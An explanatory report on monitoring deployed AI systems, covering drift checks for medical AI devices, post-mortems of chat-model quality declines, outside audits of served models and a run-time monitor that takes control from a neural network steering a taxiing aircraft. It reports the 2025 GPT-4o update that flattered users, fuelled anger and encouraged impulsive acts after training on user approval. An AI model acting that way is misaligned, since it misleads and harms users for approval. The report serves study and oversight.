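Without routine measurements, regulators rely on recalls and reports of problems. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues checked the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, so a recalled device may stay in use.

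Handley and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) read 429 safety reports that the FDA had received about AI devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases. Another 148 reports contained too little information to tell. This is unsurprising, because the person filing a report may know that a patient's bleed went unnoticed but not what the software displayed at the time.

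Neither study can show how often AI devices fail. Pan and colleagues argue that incident reports without a record of how much a device was used are useful for classifying causes but cannot support a failure rate. Ten reports would be reassuring if the device had read a million scans and alarming if it had read a thousand, but the reports don't include the number of scans. Slow declines in performance are also unlikely to produce any reports, because each miss looks like an expected error even when a device goes from missing 10% of cases to missing 20%.

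Hospitals also often have little to compare a device's current performance with. IntuitionLabs cites an audit of 903 AI devices in which roughly half had no reported clinical performance study. To detect a decline in one of those devices, a hospital would first have to measure the baseline itself.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Monitoring needs the fewest resources when it checks only the data going into the model. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes how this would work in radiology. Software first checks whether each scan is the right type, shows the right body part, comes from a scanner with settings in the permitted range and is free of excessive noise or blurring. A scan that fails can go back to the technician. The software also compares the whole stream of scans with the data from the original tests, because the mix can change even when each scan is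 acceptable.

One common measure of such a change is the population stability index, which banks have long used to monitor credit scores. The analyst divides a variable into bands and compares the share of patients in each band then and now. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in the share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. Here is a constructed example:

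| Age | Share in validation | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | 0.07 |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 30% | 0.03 |
| 65 and over | 40% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index under 0.1 is minor and one over 0.25 is large, so 0.18 would be worth investigating. But the hospital cannot tell from this rule whether patients are being harmed or whether the model has become less accurate.

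Suppose the model catches 95% of cases in patients under 65 and 80% in older patients, and the cases used to be evenly split between the two groups. Overall sensitivity was 87.5%. If older patients now account for 80% of the cases, it falls to 83%. If younger patients account for 80%, it rises to 92%, even though the inputs have drifted just as far. If the model were equally good in both groups, neither shift would change overall sensitivity.

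Comparing inputs also misses concept drift, as when a new strain of a virus produces the same fever and blood counts as the old one but leads to sepsis more often. The method is therefore best at catching broken data feeds and unfamiliar equipment, and much less informative about accuracy.

### Estimating performance without the answers

The calculation with the two age groups is a simple form of reweighting. The analyst takes old cases with known answers, gives more weight to those that resemble current patients, and recalculates the model's performance. This requires no new diagnoses, but it assumes that the model still performs as well within each group as it did before. It also fails for patients unlike any in the old data.

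Another technique estimates a model's performance from its own predicted probabilities. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and gives them an average risk of 30%, while the other 900 have an average risk of 1%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 30 of the flagged patients and 9 of the others have the disease. The estimated positive predictive value is 30%, and the estimated sensitivity is 30 out of 39, or 77%.

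Now suppose the disease changes so that the 900 unflagged patients have a real risk of 3%. The model misses 27 cases, and its sensitivity falls to 53%. The estimated sensitivity stays at 77%, because the model still assigns these patients a risk of 1%. The method assumes that the model's predicted risks match the real ones, which may stop being true when conditions change.

Cardoso and colleagues suggest other checks that do not require a diagnosis for every patient. A hospital can run two independent models on the same scan and look for disagreements, although both models may make the same mistake. It can also have experts review a fixed percentage of outputs. Estimating sensitivity requires a sample that includes patients the model did not flag, so if the disease is rare, reviewers will spend most of their time on healthy people.

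### Sequential tests and the CUSUM

When correct answers do arrive, they come in gradually, and the hospital has to decide how soon to react. If it tested every week whether the latest miss rate differed significantly from the expected one, using the usual 5% significance level, a model that had not changed would have about a 93% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. Because each test would use only that week's data, the hospital could also fail to detect a moderate decline that persists for months.

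A CUSUM (cumulative sum) addresses both problems by keeping a running score. In this constructed example, a device flags bleeding on brain scans and normally misses 10% of bleeds. The hospital wants to know if the miss rate doubles to 20%. Radiologists confirm about ten bleeds a week, and because they read every scan anyway, they can see whether the device caught each one.

Each confirmed bleed changes the score according to how much more likely the result is at a 20% miss rate than at a 10% rate. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. A correct detection is slightly less likely, at 80% instead of 90%, so it adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12. The hospital never lets the score fall below zero, because a good year would otherwise push it so low that a later decline in performance would take longer to detect.

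If the hospital sets the alarm at 3, five misses in eight consecutive cases will always trigger it. A doubled miss rate usually takes longer to detect. While the miss rate is 10%, the score tends to fall by about 0.04 per case and stays near zero. At 20%, it tends to rise by about 0.044 per case. Dividing 3 by 0.044 gives about 68 confirmed cases, or seven weeks. This estimate is somewhat too high because the score cannot go below zero, which cancels some of the downward steps. Averaging over every possible path from zero gives about 53 cases.

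The hospital can get a faster warning if it accepts more false alarms:

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms, at a 10% miss rate | Average time to detection, at a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 185 cases (about 4 months) | 32 cases (3 weeks) |
| 3 | 630 cases (about 14 months) | 53 cases (5 weeks) |
| 4 | 1,850 cases (about 3.5 years) | 75 cases (7.5 weeks) |

Raising the alarm level from 2 to 4 makes false alarms ten times rarer and roughly doubles the delay. Level 3 seems reasonable here. During the 53 cases before the alarm sounds, the device misses about 11 bleeds, five or six more than at its normal rate. Since a radiologist reads every scan, those misses may do little harm. A hospital that relied on the device alone might prefer level 2 and investigate a false alarm every few months.

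The calculation depends on the number of confirmed cases, so a hospital that sees one bleed a week would wait about a year. Pooling results from several hospitals would be faster, but the average could hide a serious problem at one of them. The test is also designed to detect a change of a particular size. If the miss rate rises to only 14%, the score still tends to fall, and the alarm may take a very long time to sound. A hospital that cares about smaller increases in the miss rate can design the test to detect them, but it will then need more cases.

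The figures also assume that cases are independent. Pan and colleagues caution that data arriving in a stream often violate this kind of assumption. For example, one badly adjusted scanner might cause four misses in an afternoon, so false alarms could be more common than the table suggests.

### When treatment hides whether the alert was right

The model in the brain scan example is relatively easy to check because the bleed stays visible on the scan whatever the doctors do next. A model that predicts future illness is harder to check, since a correct alert can lead to treatment that prevents the illness.

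Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Another ten cases would occur among the 900 patients it does not flag. The model's true positive predictive value is 40%, and its sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. The records then contain 20 cases among the flagged patients and ten among the rest, so positive predictive value appears to be 20% and sensitivity 67%.

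Nothing is wrong with the model, yet its apparent miss rate has risen from 20% to 33%, and a CUSUM on these outcomes would eventually signal an alarm. If the doctors became even better at treating flagged patients, the apparent miss rate would rise further. Retraining the model on these records could be harmful, because the new version would learn that patients with those warning signs often stay well.

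The error can also make the model look better than it is. Doctors may order more tests for flagged patients and find mild cases they would otherwise have overlooked. If they rarely test anyone else, most of the cases the model missed are never recorded, and its measured sensitivity is too high. Both effects can occur in the same hospital, and the outcome figures alone are not enough to tell which is larger.

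The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently, without showing its alerts to clinicians, as the Mass General Brigham team did with Epic's model. This works well before launch or an update, but once a hospital relies on the alerts, turning them off for everyone just to measure accuracy would be hard to justify.

A hospital could instead withhold a small, randomly chosen share of alerts and see what happens to those patients. Random choice makes the comparison fair, but some patients would miss a warning that might have helped them. This method is also slow. If a hospital with ten sepsis cases a week withheld alerts from 5% of patients, it would see about one case without an alert every two weeks and need about two years to collect 53. The ethical objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the alerts help, but a proper trial with more patients would then be more informative.

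Statistical adjustment doesn't require withholding anything. Analysts give extra weight to flagged patients whom doctors did not treat early, so that they stand in for similar patients who were treated. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, and they often don't, because a doctor may act on how a patient looks. And if doctors treat every patient with a very high score, no untreated patients are left to stand in for that group.

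Experts can also review charts and judge whether the alert was reasonable given what was known when it appeared. Their judgments depend less on how the patient fared afterwards, although seeing the outcome may still sway them. These reviews are expensive, and experts disagree. When Prenosis validated the ImmunoScore, three physicians decided which patients had sepsis, and the AUC was 0.81 or 0.84 depending on how the company combined their opinions. A hospital that relies on such reviews for monitoring could mistake the effect of a new panel of physicians for a change in the model, unless it has both panels judge some of the same charts.

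## Chat models whose quality fell after release

Providers of chat models mostly decide for themselves how to test an update, whereas a manufacturer of medical software can agree with the FDA in advance on its updates and the tests each one must pass. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest providers, both use staged release. They give a new version to a small group of users, watch the measurements, and extend it to everyone if nothing looks wrong. If a problem appears later, they roll back to an earlier good version. Both companies have published post-mortems (accounts of a failure and its causes) about times when this process failed to catch a drop in the quality of their service.

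### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes to memory and data freshness, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Each change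 had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch. Its offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users, and those who got it seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

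OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same user approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to seek. A larger test would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see problems in the model's behavior. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. This quickly reduced the problems without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch.

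Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. The software developer Simon Willison had found the company's first statement "relatively thin", but he compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

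### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

OpenAI had changed the model itself. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude also noticed worse answers, but the causes were in the servers and software that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults.

The longest-lasting bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers to handle very long inputs of up to a million tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. From August 5, a few ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to these servers and got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but the share rose after engineers made a routine change on August 29 to how they spread the load between servers. It reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming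 tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", so someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation.

A second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed an incorrect setting to servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

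The hardest fault to diagnose affected how Claude chooses its next token. The model calculates a probability for every candidate, and because it runs across many chips, the software has to combine their results to find the most probable ones. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the best token sometimes disappeared. Engineers added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024, then removed it in late August 2025 when they deployed what they thought was a proper fix. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the top tokens quickly, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled back the change and switched to an exact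 method that was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that the last two faults affected. It said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token, and still completes the task. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between models and platforms. Complaints increased on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with a routine server change made that day.

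Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers may read conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore had little to examine when someone complained on social media that Claude had got worse. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the live service, and by adding a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

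OpenAI tried something similar for Codex, its programming tool, after complaints that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, describes how engineers improved the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

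### How an average score hides a fault

Noisy evaluations miss this kind of problem because it lowers the average score only slightly. Suppose a model solves 80% of test tasks normally and 60% when its requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls to 79.84%. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to 76.8%. Even that larger drop would be hard to distinguish from noise, since two runs of 500 newly drawn tasks each would differ by that much by chance about one time in five. Engineers would need nearly a million tasks in each run to detect the smaller drop reliably. Yet a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would see the failure rate double from 20% to 40%.

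Splitting the results by server, hardware type or product setting makes such a fault much easier to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. The company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When staff broke the figures down, they found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of the service.

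The cause was a reward signal for the Nerdy personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, partly because developers reused some of the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit, so the company had to add an instruction against it to Codex.

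A breakdown of a service can only include the parts that somebody monitors. Naveed and colleagues divide a deployed system into layers, including data preparation, the model, the serving infrastructure and the user-facing application. None of the 94 sources in their review covers monitoring for all the layers.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Anthropic's next widely reported decline came in March and April 2026, when many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in its products' application layer, the software around the model. The API, through which other companies' software calls the model directly, was unaffected.

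On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. Users had complained about long waits, and internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays on most tasks. Many users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Engineers fixed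 the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

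Before this explanation appeared, users and Anthropic disagreed about what was happening. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that from late February into early March, Claude began reading less of the surrounding code before editing files. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning but had not reduced it. The lower effort setting may explain part of what the analysis found, but the bug that deleted reasoning cannot, because it was introduced weeks later.

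Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version that customers use. It will also test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go out gradually, after a "soak period" in which engineers watch for problems.

### How outsiders can check a served model

The most obvious way for outsiders to check for a decline is to run the same test set repeatedly. MarginLab does this for Claude Code with programming tasks. In early 2026, the forum user qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Such a drop would be hard to see in daily scores. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model solves about half, chance can move the daily score by 14 points in either direction. Over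 a month, with 1,500 results, that margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. The sequential methods described in the section on medical devices would suit this kind of data.

Running enough tasks is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that another project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

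A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used one in *Model Equality Testing* to test companies that rent out access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the originals for comparison. A company renting out access might quantize (compress) the weights to save money without telling its customers.

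For their main test, the researchers sent the reference model and each company's interface the same 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source and measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their characters matched. The distance between the reference model and an interface is the average similarity among the reference model's answers, plus the average among the interface's answers, minus twice the average between the two sets.

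For example, suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the company's answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a company answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources served the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than one shuffle in 100 gives a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

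One version of the test detected known alterations, such as quantization, in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints (one model as served by one company) at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the original weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they had not shared the results with any of the companies before publication.

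A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse. On a coding test, the distance between endpoints correlated only moderately with their difference in accuracy. The method can also produce both false negatives and false positives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is little better than chance. The same study found large distances between copies of the same model, apparently because providers ran it with different software.

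Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint hourly would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

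Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that limitation by looking for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. If token A's internal score exceeds token B's by d, and no other token is close, the probability of A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When d is zero, the model picks each token half the time. If a small update raises d to 0.01, the probability of A barely changes at a temperature of 1, from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it jumps from 50% to 99.995%, so an outsider who used to see both tokens would almost always see only A. Three identical answers to one prompt are too few to confirm the change, because two equally likely tokens would produce them a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of getting three identical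 answers to every one is about one in 1,000.

The team watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The other seven are unconfirmed, though another changelog entry may help explain two of them.

Other recent work looks for deliberate substitution of one model for another. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge in order to check resellers, who can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. A provider might also do this for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes this partial substitution, which adds individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write, from honest differences in settings, which shift all the answers somewhat.

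These methods check API output, so they would have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, which were in the product. Running a fixed set of programming tasks through Claude Code itself would have been more likely to catch them, but catching the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning would also have required leaving some sessions idle for an hour.

### Rapid release, fuller testing and notice

Providers argue that some problems only appear in real use. OpenAI said that it cannot predict every issue and that real-world use helps it to spot subtle changes in tone or style. How well this works depends on how quickly the company notices a problem and reverses it:

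| Fault | Released | Fixed or withdrawn | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 28–29 | About 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | 30 days or more |
| Stray characters from Claude | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Faulty token selection in Claude | August 26, 2025 | September 4 and 12, depending on the model | 9 to 17 days |
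| Lower default effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Word limits in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days |

Most of the delay came from recognising the fault and finding its cause. Restoring the old GPT-4o took a day, while Anthropic needed weeks to discover that it was sending requests to the wrong servers. A rollback also cannot undo what happened in the meantime. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already quit a job on the sycophantic version's advice. Software agents can do damage that is even harder to reverse, as a later section describes.

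The case for fuller testing before release is strongest for GPT-4o. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. A test for sycophancy would have delayed the update slightly and might have stopped it. More testing before release would have helped less with Claude's server faults, which needed checks on the live service. One of them grew worse because of a later change in traffic.

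Giving notice of changes takes much less effort than either. The housing association in the first section could rerun its 1,000 old messages whenever its provider replaced the model, if it knew when that happened. A notice also has to reach people. Anthropic listed the lower effort setting in its changelog and showed a pop-up in Claude Code, but many users still complained that the company had not highlighted it, according to Nolan. Some could not have changed the setting anyway, because the desktop version had no control for it at the time.

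Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. Such notices cannot cover faults that the provider hasn't discovered, and a company that adjusts its servers every week might send so many that customers stop reading them. When the researchers asked about suspected changes in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Customers of these companies would have had to detect any changes themselves.

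## A taxiing aircraft: a monitor that can take control from a neural network

The faults in the chat services lasted for days or weeks before engineers reversed them. When software steers an aircraft towards the edge of a taxiway, there are only a few seconds to act, so the monitor has to start the fallback itself. In 2020, a team led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, demonstrated such a monitor. The team deliberately trained a neural network badly, had it guide a taxiing aircraft, and tested whether simpler software could keep the aircraft on the pavement.

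### Why the usual evidence is not enough

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, requires a developer to show that a program does what its requirements call for and nothing else. One method is to run tests for every requirement and then look for code that no test has used. This method reveals little about a neural network, because almost every image passes through the same code and the network's behaviour depends on weights that no engineer wrote. Cofer (2020) concluded in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that nobody could yet rule out unintended behaviour in such a network by inspecting or testing it.

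Testing alone cannot supply the missing confidence either. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the tolerable rate of catastrophic failures in airliners at about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by observation alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, of testing without a failure.

Run-time assurance is an attempt to get around this. The developer accepts that the network may behave unexpectedly and surrounds it with simpler software that limits the consequences.

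### The demonstration

The team used an experimental taxiing platform built by Boeing, with support from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The network takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, known as the cross-track error, and the angle at which it is pointing. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version called TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and only these two outputs. A conventional controller turns the outputs into steering commands, so only the system's perception is learned.

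Cofer's team added three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. Another finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error. The last resort is the inertial system, which measures acceleration. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training images.

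A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A "contingency manager" then predicts where the aircraft would end up if it braked, and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary halts. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct.

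In one run, the network was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. In another, a network trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. Both times, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The individual runs Cofer presented show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would miss a drift or stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

Better training can remove some of these failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for failures in Boeing's system, then retrained the network on what they found. Retraining eliminated several failure cases and improved overall performance. A monitor is meant to catch the failures that such a search misses.

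### The parts of a Simplex system

The demonstration follows the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 and which uses two controllers. The *complex controller* does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. In the taxiing system, this is the neural network and the steering software that relies on it. The *trusted controller*, which here only has to brake, is simple enough to verify. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's paper, the trusted controller trades performance for stability and simplicity.

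The *monitor* measures the aircraft's state and predicts what could happen next. The *switching rule* uses that prediction to choose which controller's commands reach the wheels. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this abrupt switch with safety filters, which adjust the complex controller's commands gradually. Cofer's "slow" command is a compromise, since it limits the speed while the network keeps steering.

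### When to switch

Braking comes too late if the monitor waits until a wheel leaves the pavement. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. The recoverable set, R, contains the admissible states from which the trusted controller can keep the system within R from then on. An aircraft rolling towards the edge with 10 cm left is in an admissible state but probably not a recoverable one.

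Let x be the present state and D the worst-case delay, which covers the wait until the next check and the time the trusted controller needs to take effect. Let F(x, D) be the set of all states the aircraft could reach within that delay, whatever the complex controller commands. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

F(x, D) ⊆ R.

The trusted controller must be able to recover from every state the aircraft could be in by the end of the delay. If recovery is impossible from one or more of those states, the monitor switches to the trusted controller immediately. The previous check guarantees that this switch will be in time, provided the aircraft started in a safe position and the delay never exceeds D.

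Suppose an aircraft taxis at 8 m/s, the delay is 1 s, and the brakes slow it by 1 m/s². It travels 8 m during the delay and another 8²/(2 × 1) = 32 m while braking, so it needs 40 m to stop. If it drifts 1 m sideways for every 16 m forward, it will move 40/16 = 2.5 m closer to the edge before it stops, so the monitor must act while the outermost wheel is still at least 2.5 m from the edge.

Without the delay, 2 m would be enough, and that is the boundary of R in this example. The other 0.5 m is the sideways movement during the delay. The margin depends heavily on the assumptions:

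| Assumption changed | Distance to stop | Gap needed at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 2.5 m |
| Speed of 4 m/s | 12 m | 0.75 m |
| Delay of 2 s | 48 m | 3 m |
| Wet surface, braking at 0.5 m/s² | 72 m | 4.5 m |
| Drift of 1 m in 8 m | 40 m | 5 m |

Halving the speed reduces the required gap by more than two-thirds, so a "slow" command is very useful. The last row matters because the network might turn the wheel further during the delay. A cautious designer would allow for the sharpest turn possible at that speed and for errors in the measured position.

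Such caution can make the system useless. On a wet surface with the steeper drift, the gap at 8 m/s would have to be 72/8 = 9 m. If the outermost wheel has only 6 m to spare when the aircraft is on the centreline, the monitor would always prevent the aircraft from taxiing at that speed. At 4 m/s the required gap would be 2.5 m, so the aircraft could taxi.

Engineers can calculate R in advance, which makes each check quick. For some systems R is an ellipsoid, and checking whether a state lies inside it takes only a few multiplications. But a set calculated in advance has to allow for bad conditions that may not be present when the system runs. Calculating the reachable states during operation permits smaller margins but needs more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that current methods still face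 this trade-off.

### What a monitor can watch

Monitoring the aircraft's position is the most direct approach, because the harm to prevent is leaving the pavement. A position monitor can work without identifying why the network went wrong, but it needs accurate measurements. If an inertial sensor reads acceleration 0.01 m/s² too high, the calculated position will be wrong by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and by 18 m after a minute, because the system adds up acceleration to get speed and speed to get distance. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short gap in the other signals but not a long taxi.

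A novelty monitor can raise an alarm earlier, before a strange image has led to a wrong turn. Lighting is an obvious thing for it to look for. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, report how small networks performed on simulated images of a runway. The figures are mean squared errors for position and heading combined, and lower is better:

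| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A monitor that flagged night images would protect a network trained on morning images from its worst errors. If the monitor also flagged every overcast image, it would mostly raise false alarms, since the network's error barely rises in overcast conditions. Novelty also doesn't help detect mistakes on familiar images. The network trained on all four conditions has seen plenty of night images, so a novelty monitor might accept them, but the network's error at night is still at least four times as high as in any other condition.

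Paul and colleagues, most of whom work at GE, wrote their study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They designed a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Each camera feeds its own neural network through a filter that rejects abnormal images. But a rejected image produces no estimate, and if all three cameras stop supplying estimates, the aircraft may be unable to land safely. Paul and colleagues class this failure as catastrophic.

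In their design, the flight management system also announces a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Waiting for ten cycles filters out brief glitches, but at ten cycles a second it would use up the entire one-second delay in the example above before braking began. The rule also cannot detect an error that all three networks share, such as one caused by glare on a wet runway. The same problem arises when two medical models read the same scan.

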